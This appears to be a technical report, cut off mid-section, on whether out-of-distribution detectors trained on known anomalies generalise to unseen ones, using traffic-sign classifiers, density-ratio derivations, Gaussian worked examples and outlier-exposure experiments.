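# Whether out-of-distribution detectors trained on known anomalies generalise, and how overlap defeats them

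## Detecting inputs a model was not trained for

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data while the system is running. Most models are built on the assumption that every future input will come from the same distribution as the training data, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues call the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Real deployments often violate it. A detector runs alongside the model and flags inputs that seem to violate the assumption, so that the system can slow down, hand over to a person or decline to answer.

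The problem is studied as anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition and outlier detection, which Yang and colleagues treat as versions of one task. In this report, in-distribution or normal data is any input from the training distribution, and an out-of-distribution input, or anomaly, is one from any other distribution. Operational data is all the input a system receives after deployment, which is usually mostly normal with some anomalies.

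### A traffic-sign classifier away from home

Developers of a road-sign classifier for cars sold in Germany might train it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has about 40,000 images of signs in 43 classes. A car using the classifier could then encounter a foreign sign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, uses nearly the same example, in which a car built for the European market encounters a Chinese sign.

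The classifier has no output for "none of these". Its last layer, the softmax, converts 43 raw outputs, called logits, into 43 probabilities that add up to one. They add up to one even for a sign outside the 43 classes, and most of the total may go to whichever German sign looks most similar. Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, suspect that this forced division is why neural networks are so overconfident about images unlike their training images.

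In practice, how a system handles unfamiliar signs varies from sign to sign. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a sign reader trained on 41 classes, using hardware made for vehicles. The system marked one directional board of an unfamiliar format as unknown, with 91% confidence, but labelled another unfamiliar sign as an ordinary direction sign, with 50% confidence. Its safeguards act only on small or low-confidence detections, so they do not catch a large, plausible misreading made with high confidence.

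Fog or a failing camera changes the image of a stop sign, but the correct label is still "stop sign". This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. The foreign sign is an example of semantic shift, because its label did not exist in training.

Covariate shift varies in severity. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) simulated dirty lenses, blur and codec errors at five levels, from damage that leaves every sign visible to damage that makes small, distant signs nearly impossible to see. In the related *CURE-TSR* (2017) benchmark, blur, bad exposure and codec errors hurt recognition more than other conditions because they destroy or displace the structure of the sign. At some level of damage the system should refuse to classify a sign, but the data alone don't determine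 that level. In most applications, engineers want a model to cope with covariate shift and refuse only new classes, so most detection research concerns semantic shift, as Yang and colleagues note. Medical imaging can be an exception, since a hospital may prefer a model that rejects anything even slightly unlike its training scans.

Anomalies also differ in how far they lie from the normal data. Masana and colleagues call a related input, such as a sign of an unseen class, a "novelty", and an unrelated one, such as a patch of roadside background that the car's sign finder mistook for a sign, an "anomaly". Both count as anomalies here, but the related ones are usually much harder to catch, so a test that contains only unrelated ones will overstate how well a detector works.

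### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector has two parts: a function D that gives each input x an anomaly score, and a threshold τ. The detector flags x if D(x) ≥ τ (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*).

Suppose engineers test a sign detector on 1,000 normal images and 100 anomalies, and at their chosen threshold get these invented counts:

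| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Lowering τ never reduces either rate, so the claim that a detector "catches 90% of anomalies" means little without its false-positive rate.

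Neither rate depends on how common anomalies are, but the share of flags that are correct does. In this test, 90 of the 140 flags are correct. On a road where one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, the same detector at the same threshold would raise about 50 false flags for every 0.9 correct ones, so roughly one flag in 56 would be correct.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold τ varies. *Open Set Recognition using Vision Transformer with an Additional Detection Head* (2022) describes it as the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input.

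AUROC = P( D(x_anomaly) > D(x_normal) )

Suppose three anomalies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal images score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair an anomaly with a normal image. The anomaly scores higher in eleven of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

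The AUROC averages over thresholds, including ones that nobody would use on a road. Hodge and colleagues argue that for a safety-critical system, missing few anomalies can matter more than a high AUROC, though too many false alarms slow the system down and make its operators trust it less.

Some papers, including those by Yang and colleagues and Masana and colleagues, treat normal data as the positive class. This does not change the AUROC, but it means their "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" is the share of anomalies that the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. The figures below follow the table's convention.

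### Scores that need only normal data

The oldest of the common anomaly scores for neural classifiers uses softmax confidence, the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. The score is the negative of this probability, so an input scores high when no class has a high probability. Distance scores instead use the network's features, the numbers an inner layer uses to represent an image. The Mahalanobis method fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and measures how far a new input's features are from these distributions. A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the features of the closest training examples.

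Density methods fit a probability model to the normal data and flag inputs to which the model assigns low probability. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) formally defines anomalies as points where the density of normal data, p⁺(x), is at or below some threshold, and density methods follow most directly from this definition. However, Yang and colleagues report that such models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to anomalies than to normal data. Reconstruction methods train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, on normal data only, and use the reconstruction error as the score.

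These scores can look nearly perfect on German signs. Kirchheim and Ortmeier measured an AUROC of 0.990 for softmax confidence, 0.992 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.998 for an ensemble of several networks. But their test anomalies were random noise and photographs of things like rooms, landscapes and plants, with no foreign signs among them. When they changed the normal data to photographs of faces, the AUROC for softmax confidence dropped to 0.487, about chance level.

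The kind of anomaly matters as much. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) includes a nearest-neighbour score computed on autoencoder features of the same German signs. Its AUROC was 0.97 against handwritten digits, 0.86 against small photographs of everyday objects, and only 0.61 against noise. A detector's AUROC is therefore specific to the normal data and anomalies used to measure it.

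### Where examples of anomalies come from

Given results that uneven, it is natural to show the detector some anomalies in advance. The examples can come from three places.

Auxiliary outliers are a large, varied dataset used in place of the unknown anomalies, as in outlier exposure. Ruff and colleagues mention stock photographs for image models and the English Wikipedia for text models. Such data are easy to obtain, but some may be normal, and they may not resemble the anomalies the system later encounters.

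Labelled anomalies of a few known kinds are scarcer. For the sign classifier, they might be a few hundred French signs and a batch of frames from one camera fault, each checked by a person. In medicine or heavy industry, an expert has to do the checking, and the anomaly itself may be a rare disease or a wrecked machine. Having labelled anomalies also makes it easy to treat "anomaly" as an ordinary class by mistake. An ordinary classifier assumes that members of a class resemble one another, but *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out that anomalies need not, since all they have in common is that they are not normal. A classifier that learns "anomaly" as a class therefore learns to recognise anomalies similar to its examples.

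Unlabelled operational data is what a deployed system records in use, such as last month's footage from a car's cameras. It costs almost nothing to collect, and Yang and colleagues expect it to match real conditions much better than outliers that researchers collect offline. But nobody has marked which frames are anomalies. In the notation Ruff and colleagues use for contaminated training data, the data's distribution is a mixture (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the normal distribution, P⁻ the distribution of anomalies, and η the share of anomalies, which is usually small.

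### Supervised, semi-supervised, unsupervised

The literature has no settled names for detectors that use such examples. Many authors call a detector "semi-supervised" when it learns from data known to be normal, while others reserve the term for methods that also use a few labelled anomalies. Ruff and colleagues call the first usage "confusing terminology". *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses slightly different definitions, treating learning from labelled normal and unlabelled data as a special case of "semi-supervised". The table compares two of these vocabularies with the one used here.

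| Training data | Ruff and colleagues | Hodge and colleagues | Usage here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled, presumed normal | unsupervised | unsupervised | unsupervised |
| Known to be normal | in effect unsupervised | semi-supervised | unsupervised |
| Mostly unlabelled, a few labelled anomalies | semi-supervised | semi-supervised | supervised |
| All labelled normal or anomalous | supervised | supervised | supervised |

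A supervised detector is trained or tuned with examples of anomalies from any source. An unsupervised detector uses only normal data, with or without class labels. An anomaly is known if its kind was included in the training or tuning, and unseen otherwise.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier supplement the usual scores with weighted logical rules, such as that a stop sign is red and octagonal. They had no ready-made rules for faces, so they searched for some and kept those that best separated faces from pictures of textures. They list the resulting method as unsupervised, but by the usage here it is supervised, because its rules were tuned on pictures of textures.

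### The York review's claim and its condition

Hodge and colleagues say that supervised approaches tend to outperform others because they learn from true labels. They add that the training data must be complete, relevant, accurate and fully labelled, with good coverage of the distribution, or the detector will overfit and have gaps. Unsupervised methods, they say, need less tuning and are easier to explain in a safety argument, but often scale badly and rely on assumptions about the data that may not hold.

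The review gives a reason for this claim but no head-to-head measurement. It also uses the term "supervised" loosely. Its definition requires examples labelled normal or anomalous, yet it lists softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance as supervised detectors. Some results are still consistent with the claim. On faces, Kirchheim and Ortmeier's ensemble had an AUROC of 0.83 by itself, 0.90 with the logical rules, and 0.97 once they added a network trained on auxiliary outliers.

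The condition is harder to accept. Good coverage of normal German signs is expensive but conceivable, while it is much less clear what complete data on anomalies would be, since anything that is not a German sign qualifies. Ruff and colleagues observe that if the labelled anomalies did represent all the rest, the task would be ordinary classification and hardly anomaly detection. Hodge and colleagues themselves warn that a model trained on too narrow a set of anomalies may do well on the known kinds and poorly on unseen ones.

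Masana and colleagues ran a small test, using traffic signs, of whether a detector trained on known anomalies generalises to other kinds. They trained a network on half of the sign classes in a dataset from Tsinghua University, used distance in its feature space as the anomaly score, and held back other classes as unfamiliar signs. With the false-positive rate at 5%, the detector missed 5.23% of the unfamiliar signs and 0.25% of background patches. When they retrained the network with background patches as example anomalies, the miss rate fell to 0.01% for background patches but rose to 8.65% for unfamiliar signs.

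That rise may be partly due to one particular division of the classes. Over ten random divisions, the background examples made almost no difference to the detection of unfamiliar signs, even though the detector had room to improve. Without any examples, it missed about 21% of unfamiliar signs in these divisions, partly because a left-turn arrow could be among the normal classes and the matching right-turn arrow among the anomalies.

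The open question is when the advantage on known anomalies carries over to unseen ones. The answer depends largely on overlap between normal data and anomalies, which takes four forms. First, the distributions can overlap, so that the same image, such as a sign almost lost in fog, could have come from either, and no score can determine which. Second, an anomaly can closely resemble normal data without being identical to it, as the right-turn arrow resembles the left-turn one. Third, the detector's features can merge inputs that a person would easily tell apart, if the network has learned to ignore what distinguishes them. Fourth, operational data is mostly normal, so a detector that learns to treat all of it as anomalous learns mostly to flag ordinary German signs.

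## What a detector learns from examples of anomalies

The most direct way to use examples of anomalies is to train a classifier to separate normal data from anomalies and use its output as the score. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this output approaches a limit with an exact formula. The formula shows what the detector learns from the examples, and why near-perfect results on known anomalies may not carry over to unseen ones.

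### The best possible binary detector

Let p(x|in) be the density of normal data at an input x, which is roughly how often normal data produces inputs near x, and let p(x|out) be the density of the training anomalies. Let p(in) and p(out) be the shares of the two groups in training, which add up to one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is normal is

p(in|x) = p(x|in) p(in) / [ p(x|in) p(in) + p(x|out) p(out) ]

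Training pushes the classifier towards this value. Suppose it gives x a probability q of being normal. The usual loss, cross-entropy, charges −log q for a normal input and −log(1 − q) for an anomaly. With a = p(x|in) p(in) and b = p(x|out) p(out), the expected loss at x is

−a log q − b log(1 − q)

Its derivative, −a/q + b/(1 − q), is zero at q = a/(a + b), the formula above. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) starts from this result and compares it with other ways of training on anomalies.

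Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p(x|out) p(in) gives p(in|x) = r / (r + λ), where r = p(x|in) / p(x|out) and λ = p(out) / p(in). This probability increases with r, so the detector ranks inputs by the density ratio between normal data and the training anomalies. Doubling the number of anomalies in training lowers every probability but leaves the ranking unchanged, and the AUROC depends only on the ranking. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

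Ranking inputs by the density ratio p(x|out) / p(x|in) gives the highest true-positive rate at every false-positive rate on these two distributions, and therefore the highest AUROC. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. At a false-positive rate of 5%, for example, the detector may wrongly flag 5% of normal inputs. It catches the most anomalies within that limit by flagging the inputs with the highest ratio, because that is where it catches the most anomalies for each normal input it wrongly flags.

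The lemma holds for one fixed pair of distributions, but a developer does not know the p(x|out) that the system will encounter in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a detector that estimates the ratio with a classifier. The detector has to use auxiliary outliers because the real p(x|out) would have to cover every possible class outside the training set.

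### Where the formula has no value

If neither normal data nor the training anomalies have any density at x, the formula becomes 0/0. This happens when a detector trained on German signs and photographs of plants receives a Chinese sign. The network still outputs a number, but it does so by extrapolating, and the result depends on the architecture and the details of training.

An experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues shows how arbitrarily a detector can extrapolate from its training anomalies. Their normal data was CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and their training anomalies were photographs of house numbers. They trained one network with a separate normal-or-anomalous output and another with an extra class for anomalies. Both outputs have the same theoretical optimum, and both reached an AUROC of 1.00 on house numbers. On photographs of classrooms,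 which neither network was trained on, the separate output had an AUROC of 0.37 and the extra class had 0.89. Their averages over seven unseen datasets were 0.58 and 0.84.

A detector can also learn a ratio that is correct but useless. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn against resizing the anomalies with a different method from the normal images, because the network then learns to recognise the traces of resizing. It reaches 100% accuracy in training but does not generalise to other anomalies. The ratio it learns is still correct by the formula, since the traces do separate the two training sets.

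One recommendation is to choose training anomalies that have some density everywhere, so that the formula has a value for any input. This solves the problem only in theory. Uniform noise, in which every pixel takes a random value, has density everywhere, but a sample of it will almost never contain anything like a road sign, so the network learns nothing about sign-like images from it.

### Extra classes, outlier exposure and energy

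Many methods use anomalies to modify the ordinary classifier, such as the 43-class sign classifier, instead of training a separate detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out which score each method would produce with unlimited data. Here, P is p(in|x), and M is the probability of the most likely class, assuming the input is normal. The scores below are high for normal inputs, so the anomaly score is the negative of each.

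A background class is an extra class, number K + 1, that contains all the training anomalies. The optimal classifier gives this class the probability 1 − P, so using one minus that probability as the score gives P, the same score as the binary detector. Some developers instead use the highest probability among the K ordinary classes. That score is P × M, which ranks inputs differently.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), has no extra class. It trains the classifier to be as unsure as possible about auxiliary outliers, with the loss

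L = E_in[ −log p(y|x) ] + λ E_out[ −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x) ]

E_in is an average over normal inputs x with their correct labels y, E_out is an average over the outliers, and p(k|x) here is the network's probability for class k. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the probability 1/K. An input that could be either normal or an outlier pulls the network both ways, and the best compromise is a weighted average of the two targets:

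p*(y|x) = P × p(y|x, in) + (1 − P) / K

The usual score is the highest of these probabilities, P × M + (1 − P)/K.

Suppose one image is certainly a German sign, but is so blurred that it is equally likely to be a 30 or an 80 speed limit. Then P = 1 and M = 0.5. A second image has a 40% chance of being an anomaly, but if it is normal it is certainly a stop sign, so P = 0.6 and M = 1. The binary detector ranks the first image as more normal (1 against 0.6), while the outlier-exposure score favours the second (about 0.61 against 0.50).

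Bitterwolf and colleagues give a case in which outlier exposure cannot work. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs by country and the other is the same everywhere, so the best prediction for a photograph of the common side is a probability of 1/K for each of the K countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, the best prediction for a chip is the same. The two therefore get the same score, although a person, or a classifier with a background class, could easily tell them apart.

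Energy-based training uses the classifier's logits. The energy of an input is E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)), where fₖ(x) is the logit for class k. Training penalises normal inputs whose energy is above a margin m_in and anomalies whose energy is below a higher margin m_out. The optimal energy is m_out − P × (m_out − m_in), which falls linearly from m_out to m_in as P goes from 0 to 1, so the resulting detector is equivalent to the binary detector.

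| Training | Score with unlimited data | Same ranking as the binary detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | P | yes |
| Background class, scored by that class | P | yes |
| Background class, scored by the best ordinary class | P × M | no |
| Outlier exposure | P × M + (1 − P)/K | no |
| Energy-based training | rises linearly with P | yes |

Multiplying by M can only worsen detection of the training anomalies, because P is already optimal for them. It can help with unseen anomalies, because M comes from the labels of the normal data and does not depend on which anomalies the developer chose. In the house-number experiment, multiplying the separate output by the classifier's confidence raised its average AUROC on unseen datasets from 0.58 to 0.90. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend P × M as the safest choice when the anomalies are unknown, though they found little difference between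 the methods with large, varied outliers.

### The anomalies that a density detector assumes

A density detector uses no examples of anomalies, so it might seem to avoid the choice of p(x|out). Bitterwolf and colleagues show that it makes the choice implicitly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise has a density of 1 at every possible image. Putting p(x|out) = 1 into the formula gives

p(in|x) = p(x|in) / [ p(x|in) + λ ]

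If anomalies are uniform noise, p(x|out) is constant, and the best possible detector ranks images by p(x|in), their density under normal data. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) traces the idea of a constant p(x|out) to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) attributes the assumption to many classic detectors, and *FLatS* (2023) attributes it to most distance-based scores.

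Sometimes anomalies have higher density than normal data, so a density model ranks inputs the wrong way round. Zhang and Wischik give an example in which normal data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies come from a much narrower Gaussian with the same mean. The anomalies cluster where the normal density is highest, so even a perfect density model gives them higher density than most of the normal data. If the narrow Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC is about 0.06, far below chance. The density ratio p(x|out) / p(x|in) is then 10 at x = 0 and practically zero at x = 1, so it correctly marks the centre as suspicious. Zhang and Wischik think the same effect explains why models trained on CIFAR-10 give images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test images.

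Whether anomalies are uniform also depends on how one measures the input. Signs spread evenly over widths from 10 to 100 pixels are not spread evenly over areas, because area grows with the square of width. A change of measurement multiplies p(x|in) and p(x|out) by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio but remains when the density is used alone. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) concludes from this that even a flawless density model needs prior knowledge about what counts as anomalous. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that ranking by density is optimal in any representation where the anomalies are uniform. Finding such a representation requires knowing something about the anomalies.

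Estimating density and distinguishing data from noise are equivalent only in the limit of infinite data. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a classifier trained to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise with a variational autoencoder, which estimates density. Both had an AUROC of 1.00 on noise. On house numbers the classifier scored 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.21, while on classrooms the classifier scored 0.35 and the autoencoder 0.83. Their averages over the seven datasets other than uniform noise were 0.46 and 0.58, respectively. Bitterwolf and colleagues attributed the differences to random fluctuation, since noise gives neither method any information about natural images.

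### A worked example with three Gaussians

An input with a single number x is enough to show a supervised detector failing on unseen anomalies. Let normal data follow N(0,1), known anomalies N(3,1) and unseen anomalies N(−3,1). The logarithm of the density ratio between normal data and the known anomalies is

log [ p(x|in) / p(x|out) ] = −x²/2 + (x − 3)²/2 = 4.5 − 3x

This falls steadily as x grows, so the best detector for the known anomalies flags only large x. With a threshold at x = 1.645, it wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. A density detector flags inputs far from zero in either direction, so at the same false-positive rate it flags x above 1.96 or below −1.96.

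| Detector | False-positive rate | Known anomalies caught | Unseen anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags x > 1.645 | 5% | 91% | about 0.0002% |
| Flags x > 1.96 or x < −1.96 | 5% | 85% | 85% |

The supervised detector gains six percentage points over the density detector on known anomalies but misses nearly all unseen ones. Its AUROC is 0.98 on known anomalies and 0.02 on unseen ones, while the density detector's is 0.97 on both.

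The supervised detector is also confidently wrong about unseen anomalies. When trained on equal numbers of normal inputs and anomalies, it gives x = −3, the most typical unseen anomaly, a more than 99.999% probability of being normal, compared with 98.9% for x = 0, the most typical normal input. Moving left from zero takes an input further from the known anomalies, which the detector has learned to treat as evidence that the input is normal.

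*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to criticise density detectors. The normal data come from N(0,1), the anomalies come from N(2,1), and the density model is a Gaussian with an adjustable mean μ. The correct value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving μ far to the left makes the model fit the normal data very badly but raises the AUROC to about 0.92, because the detector then flags only large x. So a better density model can be a worse detector, but the gain from the bad fit depends on knowing which side the anomalies are on. If the anomalies come from N(−2,1) instead, the badly fitted model has an AUROC of about 0.08, while the correct one still has about 0.86.

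### From the formula to the missing guarantee

The general argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The best detector for a given training set ranks inputs by p(x|in) / p(x|out), where p(x|out) describes the training anomalies.
2. Unseen anomalies may lie where this ratio is high, or where it has no value.
3. Therefore success on the training anomalies, however complete, guarantees nothing about unseen ones.

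The ranking in step 1 is a mathematical result that assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. A real network may generalise better or worse than the ratio would, as the two networks trained on house numbers did. This makes its behaviour on unseen anomalies harder to predict and provides no guarantee.

Step 2 is clearly possible. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate leaves unflagged a region that contains 95% of normal data, and it will miss any anomaly that falls there. Li and colleagues also observed this in real images. They trained a network on two normal classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class of example anomalies, made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as anomalies, since these resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the normal classes.

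Detectors trained on known anomalies may still work well in practice, even without a guarantee that they generalise. Hendrycks and colleagues report that outlier exposure helps detectors find unseen anomalies. Zhang and Wischik suspect that it works because the real auxiliary images resemble the test anomalies or partly come from the same domains. They leave open when training on such images generalises.

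Detectors trained only on normal data have no guarantee of generalising either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no algorithm can learn the task from normal data if the distributions are unrestricted. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that this remains true even if no input can be both normal and anomalous. Infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample of normal data, and the pairs differ in which of the remaining inputs are anomalies.

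### Assumptions that would restore it

A detector can be built from normal data alone if there is a gap between normal inputs and anomalies, meaning that every possible anomaly is more than some known distance τ from every possible normal input. Anything within τ of a normal training example must then be normal, and the detector can flag everything else. It never misses an anomaly, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that its false-positive rate shrinks towards zero as the normal sample grows. They prove similar results for smooth densities and for normal data that fills a convex region, provided that normal data and anomalies never produce the same input. Photographs are unlikely to fill a convex region, because averaging two photographs of road signs produces a double exposure, not a normal photograph of a road sign. A gap is more plausible, but in practice the value of τ isn't given, and the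 gap would have to exist under whatever measure of distance the detector uses.

The simplest assumption that would let a supervised detector generalise is that future anomalies follow the same distribution as the training anomalies. Li and colleagues call this unrealistic in many cases, such as autonomous driving, where anomalies differ each time.

A weaker assumption is that p(x|unseen) / p(x|in) rises whenever p(x|out) / p(x|in) does. A detector trained on the known anomalies is then also the best possible one for the unseen anomalies, because both ratios rank inputs in the same order. In the Gaussian example, this holds for any anomalies with the same variance and a mean above zero. The detector trained on N(3,1) catches more than 99.9% of anomalies from N(5,1). It catches only 26% of those from N(1,1), but no detector could catch more at that false-positive rate, because the anomalies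 and normal inputs overlap too much. No single detector is best for both positive and negative means.

Coverage gives a guarantee that does not depend on the order. If the density of the unseen anomalies is nowhere more than C times that of the training anomalies, the share of unseen anomalies a detector misses is at most C times the share of training anomalies it misses. If C is 10, a detector that misses 1% of its training anomalies will miss at most 10% of the unseen ones. No such C exists for the known and unseen Gaussians, because the ratio of the unseen density to the known density grows without limit as x moves left.

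A few training anomalies from a region can still improve detection there by more than this bound guarantees. If half the training anomalies come from N(3,1) and half from N(−3,1), the best detector at a 5% false-positive rate is the two-sided rule that catches 85% of each. If only 1% come from the left, the best detector at the same false-positive rate flags x above about 1.65 or below about −3.18. It still catches 91% of the anomalies on the right, and it catches about 43% of those on the left, compared with almost none when all the training anomalies come from the right.

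## Training on large, varied collections of outliers

Even a few training anomalies from a region can greatly improve detection there. A developer who cannot predict what a system will encounter might therefore collect as many kinds of outliers as possible and hope that a few fall in every region that matters. Outlier exposure applies this idea to photographs and text, and provides the best evidence that supervised detectors can generalise.

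### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues took ordinary classifiers that used softmax confidence as their score and trained them briefly with the outlier-exposure loss. The outliers were web images from 80 Million Tiny Images for small photographs, images from ImageNet-22K (about 22,000 classes) for larger ones, and Wikipedia sentences for text. The researchers then tested each detector using eight to ten other datasets as anomalies. The table gives the average AUROC.

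| Normal data | Outliers | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Tiny Images | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of objects) | ImageNet-22K | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia | 0.827 | 0.977 |
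| Short questions | Wikipedia | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia | 0.616 | 0.893 |

These gains would mean little if the training outliers had included the test anomalies, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed every picture in Tiny Images that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and removed the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes from ImageNet-22K. They also chose the weight λ using noise and damaged normal images, such as photographs cut into 16 patches and shuffled, rather than the test anomalies.

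This keeps the training and test images separate, but they can still be of the same kind. Several of the tests on CIFAR-10 use photographs of scenes, and a huge collection of web images very probably contains bedrooms and churches too. Many of the "unseen" anomalies are therefore probably familiar kinds of image from unseen datasets. The house-number detector is a better test of generalisation, because its training outliers were natural photographs and some of its test anomalies were icons and emojis. Its AUROC on the icons and emojis rose from 0.964 to 0.998, although it had little room to improve.

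The averages also include cases where training on outliers barely helped. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalies, the AUROC went from 0.754 to 0.757. With Places365 as normal data and 69 other kinds of scene as anomalies, it went from 0.615 to 0.631. In both cases the anomalies closely resemble the normal data, but that alone does not explain the small gains, because the detector for Tiny ImageNet improved from 0.728 to 0.979 with 800 other ImageNet classes as anomalies. There, the outliers and the anomalies came from the same parent collection, which fits Zhang and Wischik's suspicion that outlier exposure works when the two share a domain.

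Outliers have to be realistic and varied to be useful. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to normal images, the classifier memorised the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, and adding real outliers raised it to 0.972. Quantity mattered less, since training on 50,000 of the 80 million web images worked almost as well as training on the full collection.

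Training on outliers can also help a density model, which does not classify images. One such model, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.158 when detecting images of house numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it further to give web images a lower density than CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC rose to 0.758.

### How few outliers are enough

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, asked how much of this depends on a huge collection. They used a harder set-up, in which one class of a dataset, such as aeroplanes, is normal and all the other classes are anomalies. The detector learns only from normal images and outliers, without class labels.

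They compared two ways of using the outliers. A plain binary classifier puts a flat boundary through its feature space and treats everything on one side as normal. A one-class method, which they call hypersphere classification, treats a ball as normal instead. If z is the feature vector of an image, the probability that the image is normal is

p(in|x) = exp(−‖z‖²)

and the anomaly score is ‖z‖², the squared distance from the centre. Training pulls normal images towards the centre and pushes outliers away from it, in any direction.

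The ball should generalise better than a flat boundary because it excludes features that are far out in any direction. A flat boundary allows the mistake from the three-Gaussian example, where anomalies on the far side looked extremely normal. Both methods count as supervised here, although Liznerski and colleagues call the one-class version "unsupervised OE".

| Normal data | Best tested method without outliers | One-class, with outliers | Binary classifier, with outliers |
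|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Bird species | 0.590 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Textures | 0.568 | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.984 |

The plain classifier was at least as good almost everywhere. The only method tested without outliers on birds and textures was Deep SVDD, an older method that scored just 0.648 on CIFAR-10, so the large gaps there are less impressive than they look. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, and the outliers still helped there.

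On the ImageNet classes, the binary classifier needed only about 256 random outliers to beat the best earlier method. It overtook the one-class method at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet and the birds. With fewer outliers the one-class method did better, as the geometric argument predicts, but that range is surprisingly small.

Liznerski and colleagues tested training with a single outlier, which can be enough if it is the right one. With the best outlier for each class, the one-class method averaged an AUROC of 0.793 on ten ImageNet classes and the binary classifier averaged 0.755. They found these outliers with an evolutionary search that maximised AUROC on the test set, so a developer facing unknown anomalies could not know in advance which image to use. With the worst outlier for each class, the binary classifier's average fell to 0.263, far below chance.

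Few images are not enough in several settings:

- When normal data is varied, the detector needs more outliers. Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task so that all classes but one were normal, and both methods then needed more outliers to do well.
- On handwritten digits and clothing, the binary classifier needed many outliers to be competitive, while the one-class method did well with one.
- When anomalies are subtle, more web photographs do not help at all. On photographs of manufactured goods, where an anomaly might be a damaged screw, the number of outliers had almost no effect. With all of ImageNet-22K the one-class method reached about 0.70 and the binary classifier 0.66, while a specialised method using pretrained features reached about 0.99.

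The manufacturing result matters most for a safety case, because it shows that a collection can be enormous and still contain nothing relevant.

### Whether the outliers surround the normal data

One explanation for the successes is that natural images lie on every side of the normal class. A boundary that separates these images from the normal data must then surround the normal data, so an unseen anomaly will also fall outside it.

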